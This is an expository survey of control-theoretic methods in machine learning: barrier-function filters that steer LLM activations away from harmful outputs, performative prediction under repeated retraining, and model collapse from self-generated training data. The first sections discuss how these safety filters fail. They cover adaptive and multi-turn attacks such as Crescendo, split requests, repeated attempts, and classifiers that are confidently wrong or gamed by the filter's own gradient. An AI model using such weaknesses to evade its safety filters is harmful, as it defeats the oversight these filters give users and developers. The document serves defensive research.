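An experiment on Gemma indicates that BarrierSteer's success depends on how it corrects the activations, as well as on detecting when to intervene. Tran and colleagues used the same learned scores only to trigger two older methods, one that pushes the activations in a fixed direction and one that removes their component along it. Standard attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time with the first method and 12.5% with the second, compared with 0% for BarrierSteer.

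A further experiment, on Qwen, merged scores for 14 separate categories of harm and reduced harmful responses from 22.8% to 0.9%. It is harder to interpret. The merging formula is

$$B = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{k} e^{-\kappa h_k},$$

and the experiment used $\kappa = 0.01$. If all 14 scores are equal, $B$ lies below them by $\ln(14)/0.01$, or about 264, so the filter probably pushes very hard whenever it acts. At $\kappa = 50$ that gap is only 0.05, and 7.6% of responses were harmful. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to the way a small $\kappa$ takes more of the categories into account. Sheer force could explain it too, and the experiment reports no measure of usefulness that would show the cost.

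### A margin that the state must keep

An ordinary barrier filter lets the state move right up to the boundary, as in the one-dimensional example, and there a small error in the score can make the filter class an unsafe state as safe. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) requires $h$ to stay above a positive margin $\varepsilon$. An ordinary filter applied to $h - \varepsilon$ would already achieve that, but the paper's filter also pushes the state back towards a larger clearance $h_c$ whenever $h$ falls below $h_c$.

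It does so with a *barrier-Lyapunov function*, which grows without limit as the state approaches the margin. One choice is

$$V(h) = \ln\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon}.$$

The filter enforces $\dot V \le -\beta\,(V(h) - V(h_c))$, where $\beta$ sets the speed of recovery. $V$ then stays finite, so $h$ cannot reach $\varepsilon$. Since $V$ falls as $h$ rises, the condition amounts to a minimum rate of change for $h$:

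$$\dot h \ge w(h) = \frac{\beta\,(V(h) - V(h_c))}{|V'(h)|}.$$

With the values Singh and colleagues use, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $h_c = 0.3$ and $\beta = 2$, $h$ must rise at a rate of at least 0.115 when it is 0.2, may stay constant at 0.3, and may fall at a rate of up to 0.28 when it is 0.4. Therefore $h$ never drops below the smaller of its starting value and $h_c$. An ordinary barrier filter would let $h$ fall at all three levels.

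The theorem applies to an idealized transformer in which depth plays the role of time, so a trajectory is one pass of a fixed text through the layers, whereas in BarrierSteer it is the growing response. The filter pushes on the first token's vector, but the classifier reads the last token's, which the push reaches only through attention. The push therefore directly changes the second derivative of $h$, not the first, so the guarantee depends on the starting rate as well as the starting score. A prompt that begins at a clearance of 0.2 must already be improving at a rate of 0.115 to be covered.

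The guarantee also requires the score to be twice differentiable, with a gradient that does not vanish. The push must be able to move the last token in every direction, have no size limit, and adjust continuously. Earlier work proved that the requirement on directions holds at any given state for almost every choice of attention weights. Singh and colleagues warn that this does not establish the requirement for a particular trained model, whose weights would need checking over the whole region that its states visit. The guarantee ends if the state leaves that region.

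The simulation has two tokens moving on a circle and a single attention head. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the unsafe boundary was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with an ordinary one. No run crossed the boundary under either filter. However, two runs with the new filter breached the 0.1 margin, which the theorem rules out. This probably happened because the simulation updates the push in steps, while the theorem assumes continuous adjustment.

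The extra clearance took about 56 times as much control effort and gave some, but limited, protection against an adversarial disturbance of the push. At a disturbance of 0.1, 18% of runs crossed the unsafe boundary, against 55% with the ordinary filter. At 0.2, the figures were 65% and 78%. The simulation did not include an ordinary filter with a stricter threshold, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the barrier-Lyapunov design and how much from aiming for more clearance.

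Singh and colleagues' guarantees apply only to the idealized model and the score. They write of their experiments that "no claim about practical LLM safety is made".

### From a safe score to safe text

Using such a theorem to keep text safe requires replacing the continuous model with a real one. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey of control theory in machine learning, describes when a network's layers approximate a differential equation. The convergence results assume that the number of layers grows without limit, and they require either weights that change smoothly from layer to layer or training that penalizes abrupt changes. A real language model has only a few dozen layers. It also draws a token at random at the end of each pass, often from a shortlist of the most probable ones. A barrier on the activations shifts the token probabilities but does not exclude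 any token.

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image over many steps. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) gives a safety proof for image generators that covers both the discrete steps and the randomness. The method starts with a set large enough to contain the noise and shrinks it to the true safe set by the last step. A filter enforces the discrete-time barrier condition at each step, so the finished image is in the safe set. The proof holds despite the random noise because the computer generates the noise and the filter can see it before choosing a correction.

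Their program enforces a linear approximation of the condition, but they saw no violations in the final samples when the rule was an exact formula, such as one requiring a patch of pixels to match a reference picture. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed representation and then decodes it into an image. There the patch came out blurred and discoloured, which they attribute to the decoder.

For language models, the evidence at this point is BarrierSteer's measured success on real networks, without a comparable theorem.

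The weakest connection is between the score and actual harm. Gadginmath and colleagues also tried neural classifiers as barriers against inappropriate images. Several times, the classifier classified an unsafe image as safe with high confidence, so the barrier condition was already satisfied and the filter stayed inactive. The mathematics worked correctly, because the image stayed in the set that the classifier defined, but that set contained unsafe images. These experiments were preliminary and give no failure rate.

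A better classifier cannot always separate safe cases from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies robots that plan with learned representations. If the representation maps a safe situation and an unsafe one to the same vector, a filter that reads only this vector and the proposed action must make the same decision about a given action in both situations. The paper also groups similar cases and counts the safe ones that share a group with an unsafe one. If 30 of 100 safe cases do, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least those 30 to stop every unsafe case.

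For text, the adaptive attacks on BarrierSteer show that some gap remains, but not what causes it. The score may have stayed positive during an attack, or the filter may have acted and the later layers produced harmful text anyway. A record of the score during each successful attack would distinguish these cases. The standard results are also weakened because the same HarmBench classifier labelled the training responses and judged the final ones, so any kind of harm it overlooks would be missing from both.

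A conversation can be harmful even if each response is safe. A user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, and a filter that checks each state separately has no rule against the combination. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. Standard attacks on the filtered Qwen succeeded 0.66% of the time, so if attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be about 48%. Tran and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

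The nearest evidence comes from steering, a different method that enforces no barrier. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that amplifying one internal feature of Phi-3 Mini made the model refuse more harmful requests, both in single messages and under Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns. Steering can evidently have effects that last beyond one message. The same change also damaged unrelated abilities.

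### When an imperfect score is still worth enforcing

Defenders of these filters can reply that every safety system relies on imperfect scores, and that a score used to change the model's behaviour may prevent more harm than one used only to record a warning. A margin also absorbs some error. Singh and colleagues show that if the filter uses a smooth copy of a classifier, and the copy is always within 0.04 of the original, a margin of 0.1 on the copy leaves at least 0.06 on the original. The same reasoning would apply to actual harm if the score's error as a measure of harm could be bounded, but nobody has such a bound, and a small margin doesn't help when a classifier is confidently wrong.

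Enforcing the barrier can also make the classifier's score less reliable. The filter follows the score's gradient to states that score well, and some of them may score well only because the classifier misjudges them. Attackers find adversarial examples in much the same way. Once the filter has raised a score, that score is no longer an independent check on safety, so a test of the filter needs a different judge.

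A fair comparison would therefore give every method the same score and vary only what happens when the score turns bad. The options include stopping the response, pushing in a fixed direction, and applying either an ordinary barrier with a strict threshold or a barrier-Lyapunov filter. Each should face attackers who know how it works, and people or an unrelated classifier should judge the results.

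The methods should also be equally strict, and Mootz and colleagues show one way to do this. They hold the robot's planner fixed and set each filter's threshold using unsafe examples not used in training. With 99 such examples, a filter that refuses every action scoring at least as dangerous as the fifth-lowest example lets a new unsafe action through with a probability of at most 5%. This holds even for a poor classifier, but a poor classifier typically refuses more safe actions, so the number of safe actions refused measures the filter's quality. In their navigation task, the filter with its own separately trained encoder refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

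The 5% bound assumes that new unsafe cases resemble the old ones, but an adaptive attacker would look for cases that don't. For language models, the comparison would need to match the methods on how many harmless prompts they refuse and how many tasks they solve, and then count successful attacks. BarrierSteer's test with a shared detector comes closest so far, but it omitted the simplest alternative, stopping the response as soon as the score turns negative.

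## Retraining on data the model has influenced

Wisconsin's education department used to estimate each public middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) report in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* that school counsellors used the scores to decide whom to help first. If such help works, some students with low scores graduate. A new model trained on their records would learn that students like them tend to graduate, and schools that relied on it would stop helping such students.

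A barrier filter acts on a model whose weights stay fixed. When an organisation keeps retraining its model on new data, the weights become the state, and each round of deployment and retraining is one step of the update rule. That rule depends partly on the behaviour of the people the model makes predictions about, and nobody has exact equations for that behaviour.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. This influence can make the prediction more or less likely to come true. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic service that recommends a clear road sends drivers there, which congests it.

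Long before machine learning, economists debated whether a forecast can be accurate if it influences the outcome. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who concluded in 1928 that it made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Let $R(\hat y)$ be the outcome that follows a forecast $\hat y$, with both between 0 and 1. Then $R(\hat y) - \hat y$ is at least 0 when $\hat y = 0$ and at most 0 when $\hat y = 1$, so if $R$ is continuous, the difference is zero for some forecast, and that forecast comes true. This proves that an equilibrium exists, but not that a forecaster who keeps revising the forecast will reach it.

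### The retraining map

Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters. The *distribution map* $\mathcal D(\theta)$ gives the distribution of the data that result from deploying that model. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a data point $z$, retraining replaces $\theta_t$ with the best model for the data that $\theta_t$ produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\varphi).$$

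A model is *performatively stable* if $G(\theta) = \theta$, so that retraining returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it minimises the *performative risk*, $\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$, the expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces. The two conditions differ because a model can lower its performative risk by predicting people better or by making them easier to predict.

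The strength of the feedback is the *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ of the distribution map. The map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if

$$W(\mathcal D(\theta), \mathcal D(\varphi)) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta - \varphi\|$$

for every pair of models. Here $W$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) points out that the basic map has no memory. The population reacts to each model as if it were the first, so $\theta$ is the whole state. If people's beliefs or tastes change gradually over many rounds, the state has to include them too.

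### Weak feedback

Suppose a model is a single number $\theta$ that estimates the mean of the data, and deploying it moves that mean to $1 + \varepsilon\theta$. With squared loss, the best estimate is the mean, so retraining gives $\theta_{t+1} = 1 + \varepsilon\theta_t$. Here $\varepsilon$ can be negative, and the sensitivity is $|\varepsilon|$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Models after a start at 0 | Stable model | Behaviour |
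|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 2 | Converges |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | 0.667 | Converges, from alternate sides |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | Alternates for ever |
| 1.2 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | −5 | Diverges |

Every row has a performatively stable model. In the last row, that model is −5, but each round of retraining multiplies the distance from −5 by 1.2. A performatively stable model is therefore an equilibrium of retraining, but it may be unstable in Lyapunov's sense.

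The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining does converge. The loss must be $\gamma$-strongly convex, which means that it curves upward by at least $\gamma$ in every direction of parameter space. It must also be $\beta$-smooth, so that its gradient with respect to the parameters changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance that either the data point or the parameters move. Then

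$$\|G(\theta) - G(\varphi)\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta - \varphi\|.$$

If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, retraining is a contraction and converges to a single stable model from any starting model. In the example of the mean, with loss $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$, both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 1, so the condition is $|\varepsilon| < 1$.

The proof compares two deployed models, $\theta$ and $\varphi$, with their successors $a = G(\theta)$ and $b = G(\varphi)$. To keep it short, we assume the parameters are unrestricted, so the average gradient is zero at each successor.

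1. On the data from $\theta$, the average gradient is zero at $a$. Strong convexity makes it at least $\gamma\|a-b\|$ in size at $b$.
2. On the data from $\varphi$, the average gradient at $b$ is zero.
3. The two datasets differ by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\varphi\|$ in earth mover's distance, so by smoothness the two average gradients at $b$ differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon\|\theta-\varphi\|$.

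Hence $\gamma\|a-b\| \le \beta\varepsilon\|\theta-\varphi\|$, and dividing by $\gamma$ gives the theorem. The ratio $\beta\varepsilon/\gamma$ compares the effect of the shifting data, which moves the successor, with the effect of curvature, which limits that movement. Seven rounds remove 99% of the initial distance from the stable model at a ratio of 0.5, but 44 rounds are needed at 0.9.

If the loss has no curvature, even very weak feedback can prevent retraining from converging. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the loss $\beta y\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1 and deploying the model makes $y = \varepsilon\theta$. Because the loss is linear in $\theta$, each retraining moves $\theta$ to an endpoint, and it alternates between 1 and −1 however small $\varepsilon$ is.

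Retraining can also converge when the ratio is above 1. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies retraining rules of the form $\theta_{t+1} = a + B\theta_t$, where convergence requires only that the spectral radius of the matrix $B$ be below 1.

Real training sets are finite, so every round adds a sampling error, which changes the deployed model and therefore the next round's data. If the ratio is below 1 and the errors are bounded, the models end up near the stable model instead of converging to it. Ignoring errors inherited from earlier rounds can also make confidence intervals unreliable. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with strong feedback that computed 95% confidence intervals for the model that retraining would have reached with unlimited data. Intervals that ignored the inherited errors contained that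 model only 89% of the time, compared with 95% for intervals that included them.

### Strong feedback and sudden responses

A population can also respond abruptly. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that can describe a simplified school. All students are alike, and $\theta$ is their predicted chance of graduating. The school helps them if $\theta$ is below ½, and they all graduate if helped and drop out otherwise. If the model predicts 0, the school helps, everyone graduates, and retraining sets $\theta$ to 1. The school then withdraws its help, everyone drops out, and retraining sets $\theta$ back to 0.

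No stable model exists here. The pair of models 0 and 1 is an attractor, which retraining reaches after one round from any starting model. Every prediction from then on has the maximum squared loss of 1. The performatively optimal model is ½, which has a squared loss of ¼.

A stable model exists even when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1, provided that the response is continuous, the loss is convex and the parameters stay within a closed and bounded convex set. However, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that finding a stable model is *PPAD-complete* once the ratio is slightly above 1. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which always exists but for which researchers do not expect an efficient algorithm. They also prove that any method that searches for a stable model through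 rounds of retraining needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

Their argument hides an arbitrary fixed-point problem inside the population's response. Let $T$ be a continuous map whose fixed point is hard to find. Choose a loss for which retraining returns the mean of the data, and let the population respond so that this mean is

$$(1-\lambda)\theta + \lambda T(\theta).$$

A model is then stable exactly when $T(\theta) = \theta$. If $\lambda$ is small, a change in $\theta$ shifts the mean by almost the same amount, so the ratio is barely above 1. But one then has to locate the stable model more precisely, because an error in $T$ appears in retraining as an error only $\lambda$ times as large.

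This result concerns the worst case with many parameters. For the mean with $\varepsilon = 1.2$, a stable model is easy to find by solving $\theta = 1 + 1.2\theta$, which gives $\theta = -5$. More generally, if the response is affine and the parameters are unrestricted, finding a stable model means solving a system of linear equations. Anagnostides and colleagues obtain hard problems with affine responses by confining the parameters to a box.

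Developers can also weaken the feedback by penalising large parameters. Adding $\delta\theta^2$ to the squared loss in the divergent example gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{1 + 1.2\,\theta_t}{1+\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 1$ this is a contraction, and it converges to 1.25. But the data then have a mean of 2.5, so the model's estimate is half the true value. Hardt argues that such a model can still rank things correctly. If each video on a platform has an intrinsic quality and predictions affect all videos equally strongly, the penalised predictions end up proportional to quality. The order can change if the feedback is stronger for some videos than for others. Hardt extends the argument to language models trained partly on their own output, with fresh human text taking the place of quality. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a heavy penalty may eliminate the desirable equilibria.

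### Stability on average

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both the missing equilibrium and the hardness result by asking for less. Their learner keeps all the models $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ that it has deployed and draws one at random for each prediction. They call this mixture stable to within $\delta$ if

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta_t) \;\le\; \min_\varphi \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\varphi) + \delta.$$

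In other words, no single replacement would have beaten the mixture by more than $\delta$ on the pooled data that all the models produced.

*Regret* is the learner's total loss over $T$ rounds minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its regret per round tends to zero for every sequence of losses, including one chosen by an opponent who sees each model first. Farina and Perdomo prove that the mixture from any deterministic no-regret algorithm is stable to within the regret per round, on average over the random data. They assume that the loss is bounded but nothing about how the population responds.

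In the proof, the learner draws a data point $z_t$ from $\mathcal D(\theta_t)$ in round $t$, so the loss on $z_t$ equals the expected loss on that distribution plus an error that averages to zero. After averaging, only the regret remains. A no-regret algorithm's bound on regret holds against any opponent, so it still holds when the opponent is a population.

Retraining only on the latest data is not a no-regret method. In the school example it loses 1 per round, while a constant prediction of ½ would have lost ¼. Retraining on all the data so far is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex and its gradients are bounded. In the school example, this method starts at 1 and then produces the models 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and 3/7, which approach ½. The outcomes still alternate, but ½ is the best single prediction for the pooled data and, in this case, is also performatively optimal.

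However, the individual models do not always settle. For example, let a model be a point $\theta$ in a disc of radius 1. Deploying it produces a data point $z$, which is $\theta$ rotated a quarter turn about the centre, and the loss is $z\cdot\theta$. The only performatively stable model is the centre. Online gradient descent, which takes one gradient step per round, is a no-regret method here if its step sizes shrink like $1/\sqrt t$. But each step is at right angles to the radius, so from any start other than the centre, the models spiral out to the edge and circle there for ever, more and more slowly.

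Every model on this path has a loss of zero, because $z$ is perpendicular to $\theta$. The models spread around the circle, so the average of the pooled data approaches zero, and any fixed model used in their place would also have had a loss close to zero. The mixture therefore satisfies the equilibrium condition more and more closely, while the models stay as far as possible from the only stable model. Learning algorithms that play games against one another can circle in the same way.

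The result is therefore weaker than Lyapunov stability, which limits how far a displaced state can stray. The theorem limits only an average over the whole path, and it does not imply that a displaced model returns. The same argument works for populations that remember earlier models, but again it guarantees only that no fixed model would have done much better on average over the sequence.

Reaching the guarantee can also take many deployments. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many models. An education department that waits years to see who graduates cannot go through hundreds of rounds. In a companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo find stable mixtures with few deployments.

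### Measuring the feedback

Applying the contraction theorem to a real system requires knowing $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. The developer chooses the loss and can calculate $\beta$ and $\gamma$, but $\varepsilon$ depends on the population. Because $\varepsilon$ is a bound over every pair of models, no finite number of deployments can establish it without further assumptions.

Hardt shows that three consecutive models are enough to find the feedback coefficient, under the strong assumption that retraining follows an affine rule with a single such coefficient. In the first row of the table, the model moves by 1 and then by 0.5, so the coefficient is 0.5. The calculation fails if the population is also changing for reasons other than the model's influence.

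Gao and colleagues need weaker assumptions, but they estimate only the derivative of the retraining map near the current model. Its size averaged 0.13 in a simulation of a school programme and 0.07 in a simulation of a router that chose between the fast and slow modes of a small language model. The router learned from which mode had given the best of five answers. Both values are small enough for retraining to converge quickly near the current model. But a simulator fitted to data generated the students' outcomes, and the router worked on standard test questions. Gao and colleagues write that in applications "the strength of this feedback is generally unknown".

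Perdomo and colleagues' original credit-scoring experiment had a similar limitation. It started from real financial records, but the researchers simulated the applicants' response with a formula and chose the value of $\varepsilon$ themselves. None of these studies estimates $\varepsilon$ for a system in use.

Data from Wisconsin schools provide evidence about a real response to predictions, but not an estimate of $\varepsilon$. The state's education department sorted students into risk categories by applying cutoffs to a continuous score. Students just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike, so a jump in graduation rates there would reveal the category's effect. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues estimated that placement in the high-risk group raised the chance of on-time graduation by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the data are compatible with no effect.

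Farina and Perdomo cite this study as empirical evidence of a discontinuous jump, with students below the cutoff much more likely to graduate than those above it. The interval does not support such a strong claim. The comparison also applies only to students right at the cutoff, since overall about 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 70% of high-risk students.

Even a real jump would not make retraining alternate as it does in the simplified school, where all students have the same score and cross the cutoff together. Wisconsin's students, about 65,000 per grade, have many different scores, so a small change in the model moves only a few of them across the cutoff. If 1% of students crossed and the help raised their chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, the state's graduation rate would change by 0.05 points.

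Better estimates would require records of what schools did with the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department ran the system from 2012 to 2023 without prescribing how schools should act on the scores or systematically collecting data on the help they gave. The feedback may be much stronger on online platforms, where a prediction directly determines what people see. Hardt considers a model's influence in real settings too large to treat as a small error.

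### Stable models that do harm

Retraining a stable model on data it has influenced leaves the model unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because a model can match the data perfectly when it has shaped them.

When feedback is weak, a stable model is close to an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data. When feedback is stronger, a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, even if retraining is a contraction.

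In a variant of their coin-flipping example, each person has a feature $X$, equal to 1 or −1, that has no bearing on success. The model predicts success with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, where $\theta$ lies between −½ and ½. The prediction is partly self-fulfilling, so the actual probability is $\tfrac12 + 0.8\,\theta X$. Retraining gives $\theta_{t+1} = 0.8\,\theta_t$ and converges to $\theta = 0$, where the model predicts ½ for everyone. With squared loss, the performative risk is $0.25 - 0.6\,\theta^2$, which is largest at $\theta = 0$.

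The risk is lowest, at 0.10, when $\theta$ is ½ or −½. The model then predicts certain success for one group and certain failure for the other, and is right 90% of the time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of lowering risk *steering*, as opposed to learning. In this case the stable model is fairer, and the optimal model gets its accuracy by making people's prospects depend on a meaningless feature.

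A model can also be stable, optimal and harmful at once. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Dong, Zhang and Ratliff, 2021) studies predictions that are fully self-fulfilling at both extremes. Let $x$ be the default rate that a bank predicts for a group of borrowers, and let $p(x)$ be the rate that results after the bank sets interest rates based on $x$. A simple curve with the right shape is $p(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$. Retraining then gives $x_{t+1} = p(x_t)$, and the stable models are 0, ½ and 1.

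Predictions that start at 0.4 fall to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.10 as they converge to 0. Predictions that start at 0.6 rise to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.90 as they converge to 1. The models at 0 and 1 are both perfectly accurate, so checking accuracy would reveal no problem with the model at 1, even though it causes every borrower to default. That model is also asymptotically stable. If the bank lowered its prediction from 1 to 0.7 for one round, retraining would bring it back up, because the region of attraction of 1 extends down to ½.

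Dong and colleagues estimate regions of attraction with a Lyapunov function, as engineers do for controllers. They approximate retraining in small gradient steps by a continuous flow and take $V$ to be the performative risk minus its value at a local minimum. If the risk curves steeply enough around the minimum and the model's influence on the data adds little to the gradient, every trajectory that starts close enough comes within a fixed distance of the minimum and stays there. They note that the conditions on the population's response may be hard to check in practice.

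## Training generative models on their own output

Predictive models change their future training data by influencing people. A *generative* model, which produces text or images, can change it directly, because its output may end up in its successor's training set. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen if language models wrote much of the text online. They defined *model collapse* as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. The models first lose the tails of the distribution, meaning its rare events. Later they converge to a distribution that has little in common with the original, often with much less variety.

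Whether this happens depends largely on what developers do with the old data. Under *replacement*, each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Under *accumulation*, each model trains on the original real data plus the output of every earlier generation. These update rules have different states, which are the latest model under replacement and the entire pool of data under accumulation.

### A Gaussian under replacement

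Suppose that the real data follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. Each generation draws $n$ samples from the current fit and fits a new mean and variance by *maximum likelihood*, which picks the parameters that make the samples most probable. The state is the pair $(\mu_t, \sigma_t^2)$. The new variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average this estimate is too small by a factor of $1 - 1/n$:

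$$\mathbb E[\sigma_t^2] = \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^t\sigma_0^2.$$

With $n = 100$, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations and 0.7% after 500. Larger samples slow the loss but do not stop it.

Sampling error is the disturbance. With unlimited samples, each fit would reproduce the one before it, so every pair of mean and variance would be an equilibrium and none would be attracting. Nothing therefore corrects an error. The mean also moves at random, by about $\sigma_t/\sqrt n$ per generation. Once the variance has vanished, the model produces a single value, typically about one original standard deviation from the starting mean.

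Statisticians often remove the bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. The expected variance then stays at $\sigma_0^2$, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99%, so repeated multiplication shrinks it in almost every run. A few runs with very large variance keep the average at $\sigma_0^2$ and make the expected squared error of the mean grow without limit, as $t\sigma_0^2/n$. With the maximum likelihood estimate, which divides by $n$, the variance also goes to zero, but the expected squared error of the mean levels off at $\sigma_0^2$.

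Rare events can disappear more simply, when a sample misses them. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. If it is absent and the next model copies the sample's frequencies exactly, neither that model nor its successors will produce the event. The set of distributions that lack the event is therefore forward invariant.

### What accumulation changes

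Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the Gaussian example but kept all the data. They prove that the expected variance then tends to

$$\sigma_0^2\,\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n},$$

which is 98.4% of the original for $n = 100$, even though the real share of the pool tends to zero.

We can see why by tracking the mean. After $t$ generations the pool consists of $t$ batches with average $\mu_t$. A new batch has the same average plus a sampling error, but it is one of $t+1$ batches, so it moves the pool's mean by only $1/(t+1)$ of that error. The expected squared error therefore grows in proportion to $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$, and stays below $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times that of the first model, which was trained only on real data.

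Accumulating data thus makes the disturbances fade, but it does not move the model towards the true distribution. If the original sample had an unrepresentative mean, the error persists in all later models.

### Real data as a restoring force

Real data can supply the pull if developers mix enough of it into every round. Suppose that each model trains on the real data plus $\lambda$ synthetic examples, all from its immediate predecessor, for every real one. With unlimited samples, the Gaussian mean then follows

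$$\mu_{t+1} = \frac{\mu_0 + \lambda\mu_t}{1+\lambda},$$

so each generation multiplies the error by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This is a contraction for every finite $\lambda$, and at $\lambda = 1$ the error halves each time.

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove a version for much more general models. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that fit the real distribution best. Their condition uses three further quantities:

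- $\alpha$ is a positive lower bound on the curvature of the expected loss at $\theta^*$.
- $L$ limits how fast that curvature can change from one data point to another.
- $\varepsilon$ is the earth mover's distance between the real data and the output of the best model.

They assume unlimited samples, and also $L\varepsilon < \alpha$, so that retraining has a unique result near $\theta^*$. If

$$\lambda\Big(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big) < \frac12,$$

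then there is some $\delta > 0$ such that retraining converges to $\theta^*$ from every start within distance $\delta$ of it. When the model can match the data perfectly, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the condition is $\lambda < \tfrac12$, or more than two real examples for each synthetic one. (The paper's conclusion prints the limit as 1, but the proof supports only ½.) The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the Gaussian mean shows.

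The result is local because the proof uses only the derivative of the retraining map at $\theta^*$. If $q$ is the left side of the condition, that derivative has norm at most $q/(1-q)$, which is below 1, so the map brings nearby models closer to $\theta^*$. The ball of radius $\delta$ is an inner estimate of the region of attraction, but the theorem does not give a value for $\delta$. "A good enough initial model" means one inside this ball, and nobody can check that for a real network. The contraction theorem for predictive models applies from any starting point, but it requires the loss to be strongly convex everywhere, which neural network losses are not.

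With finite samples, the model stays near $\theta^*$ with high probability instead of converging to it. Bertrand and colleagues' bound on its distance from $\theta^*$ depends on the sampling and optimisation errors in each round, and grows very slowly with the number of generations.

The theory was tested on image generators by fine-tuning each generation on all the real images plus a share $\lambda$ of generated ones. Every model trained on synthetic images alone got steadily worse. A diffusion model for CIFAR-10 stayed stable at every $\lambda$ up to 1, while one for photographs of faces was stable only below about 0.5. Both results are consistent with a condition that is sufficient but not necessary for stability. However, nobody measured $L$, $\alpha$ or $\varepsilon$ for these networks, so the face model's agreement with the theoretical threshold near ½ may be a coincidence.

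### Several models that train on one another

Developers also train models on the output of other companies' models. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the local analysis to this case. Each model $i$ has an amplification factor $\beta_i$, which grows with the synthetic share of its training data, and $w_{ij}$ is the fraction of its synthetic data that comes from model $j$. An equilibrium of the network is asymptotically stable if the matrix with entries $\beta_i w_{ij}$ has a spectral radius below 1.

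If two models each train on real data and the other's output, but not on their own output, the spectral radius is $\sqrt{\beta_1\beta_2}$. A model with a factor of 1.5 can therefore form a stable pair with a model whose factor is 0.5, since the spectral radius is about 0.87, which is below 1.

A network of models may converge to a stable equilibrium and still lose diversity, because the models' outputs become more alike. Suppose four models have different real data, each uses as much synthetic as real data, and each draws its synthetic data equally from all four. If every model reproduces the average features of its training mixture, the variance between the models' average outputs at equilibrium is at most a quarter of the variance between the averages of their real datasets.

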